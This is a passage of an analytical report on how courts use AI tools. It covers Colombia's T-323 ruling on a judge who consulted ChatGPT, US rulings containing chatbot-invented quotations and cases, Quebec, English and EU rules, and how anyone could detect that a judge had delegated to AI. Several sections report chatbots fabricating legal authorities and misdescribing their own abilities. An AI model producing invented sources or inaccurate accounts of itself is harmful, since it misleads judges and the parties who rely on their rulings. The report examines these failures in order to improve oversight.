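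Liu Zhuang, a University of Hong Kong legal scholar who interviewed about 20 Shenzhen judges and developers, told Yicai that the judge makes a preliminary decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Wu and Lin recommend a similar order because it limits anchoring. Liu worries about a different danger, an "echo of bias", in which the model supplies well-organised arguments for whatever the judge first thought and so makes a mistaken judge more confident. He stresses that there is still insufficient evidence of this effect. A similar-case search could help by showing the judge contrary rulings, provided the judge remains free to reject them.

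Yicai also reports that some people in the courts fear software that drafts judgments or guides their outcome will go beyond assisting judges and affect their independent decisions. Liu thinks the risks of wider use are small, but he too wants courts to publish more judgments so the public can check their work.

In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court consulted legislators, scholars, lawyers and government bodies on new draft Opinions on AI-assisted adjudication. The court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) reports that participants agreed that judges must lead, that quality must come before speed, and that courts should expand the system gradually after thorough testing. They also agreed on enforcing both the judge's responsibility for the trial and the duty of court presidents and division heads to supervise it. The two duties can coexist, but a division head who may be held responsible for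 poor supervision has a strong reason to act on every alert.

The text was still a draft when Legal Daily's *听取各方面意见 规范人工智能辅助审判工作* (2026) covered the meetings on 23 November. One participant suggested consulting more frontline judges. Officials from central government bodies proposed a separate chapter on prohibited uses. Such a chapter could settle whether a superior may see an alert, or demand an explanation for it, before the judge issues the judgment.

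## Rulings written with chatbots in Colombia, New Jersey and Mississippi

Judges in Shenzhen reportedly make a preliminary decision before a language model drafts the reasons for it. If the draft comes first, a judge may never form a separate view to compare with it. Unlike a risk score, a draft ruling already connects the facts and law to a conclusion, so a judge can accept that conclusion without realising that they would have decided differently on their own.

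### How a draft can hide a disagreement

Suppose a court hears appeals that have only two possible outcomes. A judge working alone would get 80% of them right, a chatbot's drafts would also be right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The cases then divide as follows:

| Judge working alone | Chatbot's draft | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% |
| Right | Wrong | 16% |
| Wrong | Right | 16% |
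| Wrong | Wrong | 4% |

If the judge decides before reading the draft, the judge and the draft disagree in 32% of cases, and each disagreement is a reason to look again. An error goes unflagged only in the 4% of cases where both are wrong.

Now suppose the judge reads the draft first and adopts its answer in three-quarters of the cases where they would have disagreed. Open disagreement falls to 8% of cases. Wrong rulings made without that warning rise to 16% of cases, which is the original 4% plus three-quarters of the 16% in which only the draft was wrong. Before any second look, the judge is right 80% of the time whether or not they read the draft first. But reading it first removes most of the warnings, and with them most of the chance to do better than 80%. These figures are invented, and a real chatbot will probably make some of the same mistakes as the judge, so there would be fewer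 warnings to lose.

### Four questions about an autistic child

In 2022 a mother in Cartagena, Colombia, asked her son's health insurer to stop charging copayments and usage fees for his autism therapy and to pay for his transport to the sessions. When the insurer did not resolve her requests, she brought a *tutela*. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System* (Herrera, 2024) describes this as a constitutional mechanism. It lets anyone ask a judge for quick protection of a fundamental right. These facts come from *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), in which Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case and gave the mother and son the names Blanca and Emilio.

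A municipal judge ruled for Blanca in December 2022. The insurer appealed, arguing that autism was not strictly a mental disability and that no doctor had ordered the transport. On 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the ruling. Near the end of his judgment, he said he would use artificial intelligence to extend the arguments for the decision he had adopted. He then copied four questions he had asked the free version of ChatGPT, along with its answers, into the judgment.

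In March 2024, staff at the Constitutional Court put the same questions to ChatGPT again:

| Judge's question | Answer in the 2023 ruling | Answer in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic child exempt from usage fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It varies by country |
| Should judges grant tutela claims in these cases? | Probably, if the fees harm the child's right to health, but each case is unique | It depends on the country's law and the facts |
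| Is charging the fee a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases | Staff forgot to ask |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes | No access to case law, though courts in many countries have |

Law 1753 is a national development plan and does not govern these fees. The circuit judge wrote that he had checked the information before using it, so either he missed the mistake or his check was superficial.

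Two other staff members added context to their questions, one by introducing herself to ChatGPT as a law student in Colombia and the other by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge. The answers they received dealt with Colombian law and differed from each other. The Corte Constitucional concluded that the answers change over time and with the context a user supplies. That is very likely true, but the staff ran each version only once, so some of the variation may have been random. The court also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, and took its negative answer as a sign that the tool can identify its own limits. This is weak evidence, because chatbots can misdescribe their own abilities just as they can misstate the law.

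### Why the ruling stood

Neither Blanca nor the insurer had complained about ChatGPT. The Constitutional Court chooses which tutela rulings to review, and it initially passed over this one. Two of its justices and the national ombudsman then pressed for a review because no Colombian law or precedent covered judges' use of such tools. The court examined on its own initiative whether the ruling was valid, to find out whether a judge or a machine had decided the case.

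It concluded that the judge had reached his decision before turning to ChatGPT. He had first stated his position, then listed the constitutional provisions and a 2016 precedent about another autistic child who needed transport and relief from fees. He had applied these to Emilio and found that the fees kept him from health care. The questions to ChatGPT appeared only after this reasoning. In sworn testimony, the judge said that he had made the decision by traditional methods and had used the chatbot as another working tool, much like looking up a document in a library catalogue.

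Because of this order of events, ChatGPT had not replaced the judge's reasoning, so the court found no violation of due process and left the decision valid. It still called his use of the tool improper because he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility, though he had protected the child's privacy by entering no personal data.

But the order of a judgment's paragraphs does not prove the order in which the judge thought. A judge could ask a chatbot for the answer and then write a conventional judgment. The judge's testimony supports his account, but he was defending his own ruling, as Judge Horne was in *Loomis*. The facts he did not control are better evidence. The municipal judge had already reached the same result, the 2016 case was very similar, and the Constitutional Court found good grounds of its own for the exemption.

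The court did correct the remedy. The earlier orders covered transport only to the therapies prescribed at one medical assessment, and some clinics did not know they had to waive the fees. The court extended transport to all the care that Emilio's diagnosis requires and told the insurer to inform the clinics of the waiver. None of the four questions put to ChatGPT had mentioned transport, so its answers supported what the judge had already decided but did not help him with transport, where his order fell short.

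Consulting a chatbot after making a decision is a useful check only if the judge is willing to reconsider. This judge's questions were unlikely to produce reasons against his ruling. He asked whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases, but not whether it had ever refused such a claim. He also said he wanted to save drafting time, although he had already written a complete set of reasons. The court worried that searching with a chatbot and then verifying its answers could increase a judge's workload.

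### The conditions the court set

T-323 allows judges to use AI for administration, managing documents, supporting case work, and correcting or summarising texts. It forbids them to let AI replace their own reasoning when they interpret facts, weigh evidence, give reasons or decide. The court set out twelve principles for judges and staff, and explained three of them in detail:

- Transparency: the judge must tell the parties about the tool, why it was needed, how it works, what data went into it and where its output appears in the decision.
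- Responsibility: the judge must have training, understand the risks and verify what the tool produces.
- Privacy: the judge must protect personal data, and may not enter private case data into a tool that a private company owns.

Copying the questions and answers into the judgment was therefore not enough. The court also wanted judges to avoid asking a general-purpose chatbot how to resolve a case. They could ask what autism is, or which sources to read on the health rights of autistic children, as long as they treated the answers as risky. But chatbots are prone to inventing cases when asked for sources, so using them to find sources depends heavily on the judge checking the answers.

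The court did not make it a general rule that judges must decide before consulting AI. A judge may read an AI summary of the evidence before forming any view, although the summary may then shape the outcome. The ban on replacing human reasoning covers the most obvious abuse, a judge signing whatever the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to apply to a judge who reads a draft, thinks about it and agrees.

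The court also warned that false chatbot output can invalidate a ruling by making its reasons false. The wrong statute did not invalidate this ruling because the judge had given other reasons that supported the result. Relying on such other reasons as the test has the same drawbacks as Wisconsin's rule for risk scores.

Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs such a ruling or the creator of the program is responsible for its errors. T-323 places the duty to check on the judge and requires an identifiable human to answer questions about the decision. It also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which runs Colombia's courts, to issue guidelines within four months and find out which judges had used AI. The Consejo (2024) sent the judgment to all court staff. Hidden use will be difficult to find, since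 the court observed that cases had come to light only when judges declared them.

### An intern and a law clerk

The two American incidents became public because lawyers found mistakes. On 30 June 2025 the federal court in New Jersey published an opinion by Judge Julien Neals that refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. On 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to the court about errors in it. Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, lists three kinds:

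- quotations attributed to the defendants, who said that they had never made the statements
- quotations attributed to court decisions that do not contain them
- cases whose outcomes the opinion misstated

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. The company was not asking him to reconsider the result, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the lawyers' letter did not mention AI. In late August, Neals filed a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the case.

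Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued the second order on 20 July 2025. It temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the order referred to things that did not exist, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* describes both judges' rulings as containing made-up elements. The defendants filed an unopposed motion to clarify or correct the order, and the court replaced it on 23 July.

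Senator Grassley asked both judges in October whether they or their staff had used AI, and they replied through the Administrative Office of the US Courts. Neals (2025) said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff this only orally. Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to combine public information from the case file. He did not say whether his chambers had a rule against this.

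Both judges said that their staff had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual layers of review. Both wrote in their letters, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The identical wording suggests some coordination, so the letters are weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before the court published it.

### What the judges accepted

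Neals accepted a "judicial responsibility" to make sure that his opinions are accurate, thorough and complete, and Wingate wrote that it was his job to ensure the veracity of the cases he cites. Yet both mainly blamed human error in their chambers. Wingate cited a lapse in human oversight, and Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept because he had already banned the practice that caused it.

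Human error and AI error both contributed. The chatbots made it easy to produce convincing false material, and the chambers failed to stop it, though a proper review might have caught the errors. Wingate had earlier called the mistakes "clerical", meaning that staff had failed to confirm information and that the core legal reasoning was sound. Most people would use that word for a wrong date or a missing page, and would expect a stronger one for facts or sources that do not exist.

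The consequences for the judges were mild. Each tightened his procedures:

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | Law school intern | Law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, legal research | Perplexity, drafting |
| Time before removal | 23 days | 3 days |
| New safeguards | Written ban on generative AI, stricter review of opinions | Second clerk reviews every draft, staff attach printouts of all cited cases |
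| Action against staff | "Appropriate action", with no details | "Appropriate action", with no details |

Lawyers have faced harsher treatment. T-323 recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer and his firm for filing false case citations from ChatGPT. Grassley argued that judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers before them because their rulings are binding. The usual answer is that judges account for ordinary mistakes by giving reasons that can be reviewed on appeal. This suits a considered decision that turns out to be wrong better than a case in which the judge explains that the published text was never meant to be his decision.

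A senator's inquiry can also threaten external independence, particularly when one of the rulings blocked a politically contested state law. Grassley's questions about AI use and confidential data concerned how the chambers worked and did not require either judge to defend a result. He also asked them to restore the original orders to the public record. Wingate refused because litigants might cite a flawed order, and Neals gave the same reason for removing his. A clear "withdrawn" label would have met that concern while letting the public compare the versions. Wingate's original order is still in the case file as an attachment to a motion.

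The corrected New Jersey opinion has a footnote, quoted in Neals's letter, saying that the court inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. It does not mention ChatGPT or the false quotations. The footnote falls well short of T-323's standard of transparency, because a party reading it would not learn which parts of the earlier reasoning to distrust.

The letters also don't show whether either judge had formed a view before the draft existed. Neals's second opinion reached the same result as his first, so the chatbot may never have affected the outcome. But that result was already public under his name, so the second opinion was not an independent test of the first.

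### What surveys and court trials can detect

Neals notes that federal courts now have interim guidance permitting judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools. Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 112 federal judges about AI in 2026. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for results near 50%. Judges can also report only the use they know about, so in June 2025 Neals could honestly have told a researcher that nobody in his chambers used ChatGPT for research.

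The word "use" is unclear. Neals distinguishes generating text from using ordinary research tools that now have AI built in, which he regards as unavoidable. Both chambers also check citations with software that contains AI. A judge who answers "no" to a survey about AI use may mean only that they do not use a chatbot.

Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside, California, have tested Learned Hand, an AI tool made for judges. Official testing gives staff an approved tool, which should reduce the temptation to use another one in secret. But someone who lost a motion in Riverside could not tell from a general notice about the testing whether the software had summarised their evidence or drafted the ruling. Under T-323, the judge would have to disclose what the tool was used for and where its output appears, so that the parties could contest it.

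### A chatbot compared with a law clerk

Judges relied on other people's drafts long before chatbots existed. At a 2024 university discussion of T-323, which Bravo Colina (2024), in *El uso de las herramientas de IA en procesos judiciales*, compiled, a speaker equated a judge who signs a text he has never seen with one who takes it from ChatGPT. The comparison is fair as far as it goes. In both cases the judge has failed to decide, and a clerk's draft can steer a judge's conclusion just as a chatbot's can. But the two sources of drafts differ in how well a judge can control and question them:

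| | Law clerk | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The judge chooses the clerk, sets the rules and can impose discipline | The judge can stop using it, but the supplier controls its training and updates |
| Confidentiality | The clerk owes the court a duty of secrecy | The supplier may receive and reuse whatever the user enters |
| Common errors | Misreading a case, missing an argument | The same, plus invented quotations and sources that look genuine |
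| Questions about the reasoning | The clerk can explain what they read and admit what they did not | It generates a new explanation, which may not reflect how it produced the draft |

Both American judges wrote that their staff had entered no sealed or other non-public information. The Corte Constitucional noted that ChatGPT's terms allowed OpenAI to use what people typed into it to develop its tools. A court can reduce the risk to confidential information by contract or by running its own system. In T-323, the Corte Constitucional encouraged Colombia's courts to build their own.

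The greater danger in the American cases came from combining the clerk and the chatbot. A judge who questions a clerk about a draft assumes that the clerk has read the cases and thought about them. If the clerk took the passage from a chatbot, the clerk may know no better than the judge why a case appears there. The judge seems to be getting a second human opinion, but may only be getting the chatbot's answer from a trusted person. If clerks were required to mark AI-generated passages, the judge would at least know which parts to check afresh.

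Wingate's new safeguards should catch most invented cases, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. They would be less effective against false statements about the evidence, like the quotations attributed to CorMedix. The second clerk and the judge also still begin with a finished draft.

### Testing whether the draft changes the decision

No published experiment appears to have tested how reading an AI draft first affects judges' conclusions. The closest evidence in this area is the anchoring that Wu and Lin observed among Shanghai prosecutors. But people anchor more easily on a number than on an argument, and a judge may spot a flaw more easily in written reasons than in a bare score.

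Researchers could test this with a mock appeal like the war crimes case that Spamann and Klöhn used. They would give each judge a draft that either upholds or overturns the lower court, chosen at random. Half the judges would read the draft before the briefs, and the other half would first write down a provisional answer. For each half:

effect of the draft = share of judges who uphold after a draft that upholds − share who uphold after a draft that overturns

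If recording a view first protects judges, the effect should be smaller in that half.

The main obstacle is finding enough judges. If the shares were 60% and 40%, researchers would need about 95 judges for each version of the draft to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the order of reading matters would take several hundred more judges, far more than took part in the earlier experiments with federal judges. Courts already trying out drafting tools could collect the evidence over time. Judges would record a provisional ruling before reading the draft in a random half of cases, and the courts would compare how often final rulings depart from the drafts between the two halves.

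## Rules that reserve the decision to the judge: Quebec, England and the European Union

Judge Neals's oral ban on generative AI did not stop his intern from using it. Quebec, England and Wales, and the European Union have more detailed written rules, all of which reserve the decision to a human judge. These rules give much less guidance on what a judge should do when a tool's output conflicts with the judge's own view, or on how anyone would discover that the output had determined the decision.

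### Quebec's guidelines and the fraud judgment

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec court decision cited case law that did not exist. National's *Where's the source for this?* describes the case as a commercial fraud dispute in which the Superior Court awarded more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

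The report created a sense of urgency, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), but the courts were already working on the problem. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) acknowledges that by 2024 several judges were using such tools personally, without oversight. The court then ran a supervised 98-day pilot with 22 volunteer judges, which ended in March 2026.

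In September the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced joint guidelines. The text, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, lets judges consider generative AI, under strict conditions, for:

- correcting, rephrasing or translating texts they have already written, except draft judgments
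- administrative tasks unrelated to judicial reasoning
- a chronology of facts that the judge has already identified
- a purely descriptive summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of events
- finding information in a specific document, as opposed to searching the web

Judges should not use it for:

- substantive legal reasoning
- analysing or classifying the facts
- assessing evidence or credibility
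- determining the outcome
- drafting any part of the analysis, reasons or orders in a decision
- finding outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have had no chance to debate

The wording is stricter in some places than in others. The second list is headed "not recommended", but under the next paragraph judges "must not" use AI to determine an outcome or write reasons. The courts' press release, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026), describes the whole document as recommendations.

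The confidentiality rules also restrict some of the uses on the first list. Judges should not give a tool their notes on a pending case, and a list of events that a judge has picked out for a chronology probably counts as such a note. They also should not submit recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose, and the courts had no approved tool when the guidelines appeared. In practice, a cautious judge in Quebec can use generative AI for very little in a pending case.

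The distinction between descriptive and normative selection is the hardest to apply. A tool may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. Yet every summary leaves things out. If a witness hesitates twice over a date and the summary gives only the date, the tool has removed something that bears on credibility, even if every sentence is accurate. The guidelines therefore require the judge to check the summary against notes, the recording or the transcript. According to the guidelines, these checks can cancel out the time saved.

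### An award annulled for delegation

A separate Quebec case shows what can happen when a decision-maker delegates to AI. An arbitrator rejected a $1.225 million claim against the public body Santé Québec because he considered it out of time. According to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, the losing side looked up the authorities he cited and could not find them. Each was either invented or given the citation of an unrelated case, and neither party had argued any of them.

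Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court annulled the award because he found that the arbitrator had delegated his role to a program, although the parties had chosen him for his own expertise. Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) explains that a court cannot annul an arbitrator's award for a legal error. Sheehan considered the nature of the breach, whether it damaged the integrity of the proceedings, and its effect on the award. The false authorities were the only legal support for the arbitrator's reasoning. The law firm BLG (2026) notes that Sheehan avoided a general ban on AI and summarises the principle as allowing assistance but not delegation.

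A comment posted under the Droit-inc article in the arbitrator's name disputes the finding, saying that he wrote the entire award himself and that the references came later, after the reasoning was complete. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a similar account from the judge in T-323, but that judge had cited a real precedent and real constitutional provisions before turning to ChatGPT. Sheehan had no such material to rely on, and inferred delegation from the false references on the balance of probabilities. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because someone can reach a conclusion unaided and then ask a chatbot for references to support it.

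### Two sets of guidelines for the same judge

On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, chaired by the country's chief justice, published revised guidelines for federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, reports that the council sorts uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited. Judges may not use AI to resolve questions of law or fact, assess credibility, exercise discretion, or decide guilt or sentence. They also may not upload court documents to tools outside the court's control.

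The council differs from Quebec's courts on the limited category of uses. In this category, a judge may use AI, with independent verification, to spot inconsistencies in the evidence, identify the usual range of sentences or damages, or translate preliminary reasons. Quebec's guidelines advise against using AI to assess evidence and against entering draft judgments into it at all. If a Superior Court judge in Montreal wants to use software to look for contradictions between two witnesses, the council therefore allows it with verification, but Quebec's guidelines advise against it. The judge can comply with both by following Quebec's stricter guidelines.

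The permission to use a tool for sentencing ranges is the more interesting one, because the judge may favor a sentence outside the range. Suppose a judge is considering 18 months and the tool gives a usual range of 24 to 36 months. Independent verification will show whether that range is accurate, but not whether this offender's sentence should fall within it.

### England and Wales: approve every output

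In England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, is mainly for the senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. It sets out a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decisions without replacing them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies five core principles in the statement and mentions pilots ranging from summarising documents to transcription.

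Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes rules that bar AI tools from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing the judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. All oversight of the development, testing and deployment of tools goes through a central steering group, and people can escalate concerns to it.

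The other document is guidance for individual judges. EIN, an immigration law information service, reproduces the current version, dated 31 October 2025. The guidance states that AI can help with summaries and administrative work, but advises judges against using public chatbots for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify. It keeps the ordinary rule that judges do not usually have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published when it released the guidance, Lord Justice Birss stressed that judges are personally responsible for all material produced in their name.

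Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful". He defended this by saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise whether the text was acceptable. That is a good test when the judge knows the answer, but a judge who asks for a summary of 3,000 pages does not know it in advance, and can verify the summary fully only by reading them all.

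The English rules also concern tools used by judges or on their behalf. Probation officers in England and Wales already include statistical reoffending scores in their sentencing reports. A score that reaches the judge in someone else's report, as Eric Loomis's did, may not be covered by the approval rule, because the judge reads it as evidence without using the tool.

### The EU AI Act: which court tools are high-risk

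The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding legislation. Most of its duties fall on whoever builds a tool (the "provider") and whoever uses it under their own authority (the "deployer", here usually the court). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Point 8 of Annex III classes a system as high-risk if it is intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

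Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, leaves out purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. Article 6(3) adds an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a computer that predicts a named defendant's behaviour from personal data is profiling. Applied to the tools discussed so far, the rules give roughly these results:

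| Tool | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that scores a defendant's risk for a judge | Yes, if it meets the Act's definition of AI |
| A language model built to draft reasons for a court | Yes |
| Similar-case search that interprets law for the judge | Yes, unless its role is narrow or preparatory |
| Deviation alert before a judgment is final | Depends on whether it is meant to influence the judge |
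| Software that anonymises judgments | No |

To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer how to produce its outputs. A worksheet that a probation officer adds up by hand, as in Virginia, would probably fall outside the Act, even if it influences sentences as much as software does.

Article 6(3) can exempt a system that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, provided it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Whether this covers a deviation alert like Jiangsu's is debatable. A supplier's argument that the alert only detects departures looks weak, because the alert arrives before the judge issues the judgment and is meant to make the judge reconsider.

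The words "intended for use" normally refer to the purpose the provider states, and OpenAI did not offer the free version of ChatGPT as a tool for judges. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a single judge would do this by typing in four legal questions, as the judge in Cartagena did. The Act therefore applies more clearly to official court software than to the private chatbot use behind the Colombian and American incidents.

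The Act's plainest statement of principle is in Recital 61, which says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides how courts read a law but does not by itself create a duty. The enforceable provision is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

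Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer clearly explain a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right may not help a defendant when the judge disagrees with the tool. If the tool recommends detention and the judge detains, the defendant can ask what role the recommendation played. If the tool recommends release and the judge detains anyway, the decision arguably does not rest on the tool's output, so Article 86 may not apply, even though this defendant has more reason to want to know what the tool recommended. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system, and national rules on access to the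 case file may let the defendant see the recommendation itself.

Courts do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Courts may have longer for software already in use, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it earlier.

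### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

European data protection law already applies, and under it a human signature does not by itself show that a human made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of the method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

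Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank did. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice disagreed, in three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term and can include calculating a probability.
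2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the calculation was a form of profiling.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court also worried that there would be a loophole if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank could not give one. A score that the recipient draws on strongly is therefore itself an automated decision, and it is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

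In 2025 the Court held, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a company invoking trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* required only a written warning about secrecy.

### A judge who almost always follows the score

The GDPR generally applies to civil courts, but it does not cover the work of criminal courts in prosecuting offences or enforcing penalties. Directive 2016/680 governs that work through each member state's legislation. Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

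SCHUFA was about the GDPR, so applying its reasoning to criminal courts is an inference. But the two provisions are worded similarly, and the same loophole could arise. If the reasoning carries over, whether a decision was the judge's or was determined by the score would depend on what the judge does in practice, not on the judge's signature alone.

Suppose a tool scores 200 defendants and labels 40 of them high-risk. The judge detains 38 of those 40 and releases 130 of the other 160. The judge's overall rate of agreement with the tool, 84% (168 cases), looks less alarming than the 95% detention rate among defendants labeled high-risk. The 95% rate is the closer match to SCHUFA, where the concern was what followed from a bad score.

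Even 95% agreement does not prove that the judge draws strongly on the score. At that same rate, the score accounts for a net increase of only two detentions if the judge would have detained 36 of the 40 without seeing it, but 23 if the judge would have detained 15. Dane County's judges matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without having seen it, so a court that wants to apply the SCHUFA test fairly needs to compare decisions made with the score to decisions made without it.

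The American judges studied earlier would probably pass the SCHUFA test, because bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, and Virginia's courts rejected more than half of the recommendations to divert offenders. A busy court that handles minor cases in bulk and has no time to look past the score is more likely to fail.

There is also a good argument that a court differs from a bank, because the defendant can speak to the judge, receives reasons and can appeal. A genuine hearing may be the human intervention the law requires, but that depends on what the judge does with it. If the reasons only repeat the label and the supplier keeps the formula secret, the defendant is in much the same position as the woman who was refused a loan.

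A judge who wants to avoid the problem could record a provisional view in advance, as suggested for sentencing in Wisconsin. That would be much better evidence that the decision was the judge's own than rejecting an occasional recommendation for the sake of appearance. Judges should not do the latter, because it would lower the agreement rate by harming whichever defendants were chosen.

### What the rules provide when judge and tool disagree

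All of these rules give the judge the last word, but they differ in what they require of a judge who uses it:

| Rules | When judge and tool disagree | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | An optional checklist asks whether the judge can reject any suggestion without justification | Parties who check the judgment, any record the judge kept |
| English statement and guidance | No procedure, but the judge may use only outputs they have approved | Parties who check the judgment, concerns raised with the steering group |
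| EU AI Act | The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output | Notices, explanations and system logs, once the duties apply |
| EU data protection law | A right to human intervention where the law permits an automated decision | Requests for access, complaints, supervision within the courts |

Quebec's checklist is the most explicit of these rules. It lets judges reject a suggestion without justifying the rejection, though they still owe the parties reasons for the ruling itself. Judges therefore have no reason to prefer agreement, which answers UNESCO's worry about judges having to explain themselves only when they depart from a suggestion. In China, by contrast, Luo found that judges had to justify flagged drafts to court leadership, even though the 2022 Opinions gave them the right to decline AI assistance. But Quebec's checklist is optional and has no legal force.

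Article 14 is binding but guarantees less. A court could give its judges a working override button but require three pages of explanation each time they press it. Judges could still disregard the output, so the design might satisfy Article 14 even though few would do so. The requirement that the overseer have real authority might rule this out, but the text does not address the extra work of disagreeing. Wisconsin's conditions for COMPAS, by contrast, require judges who use the score to give reasons that support the sentence independently of it.

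None of the texts distinguishes between kinds of disagreement. Any of them could include a simple instruction for judges to report errors in data or law to whoever maintains the tool, and to address disagreements about aims only in their judgments.

### How anyone would find out

Quebec's guidelines do not require judges to disclose AI use, and they provide for no audits or sanctions. Their optional checklist includes whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. That record would be excellent evidence, but it is part of the judge's confidential deliberations, and the guidelines give nobody a right to see it. The Canadian Judicial Council holds that judges generally need not disclose their individual use of AI, but that courts must be open about the systems they deploy. T-323 is much stricter because it requires Colombian judges to tell the parties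 where a tool's output appears.

A party who doesn't know that a summary came from a language model cannot point out what the summary missed, which is a reason for disclosure. The argument against disclosure is that judges do not list the books they read or the colleagues they talked to, and that a party could use any mention of a spelling tool as a ground of appeal. Limiting disclosure to tools that handled evidence or contributed to the judge's reasons would meet most of this objection.

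Unless judges and arbitrators disclose their use of chatbots, outsiders can detect a breach only through visible mistakes. Invented authorities exposed the Quebec arbitrator, and false quotations exposed the two American rulings. Suppose chatbots effectively decide 100 judgments, 10 of which contain an invented case. If the parties notice half of those, the public learns of five breaches. If a better model invents a case in only two of the 100 and the parties again notice half, the public learns of one, although judges have delegated just as often. Fewer scandals could therefore mean that judges are obeying the rules or only that the tools have improved.

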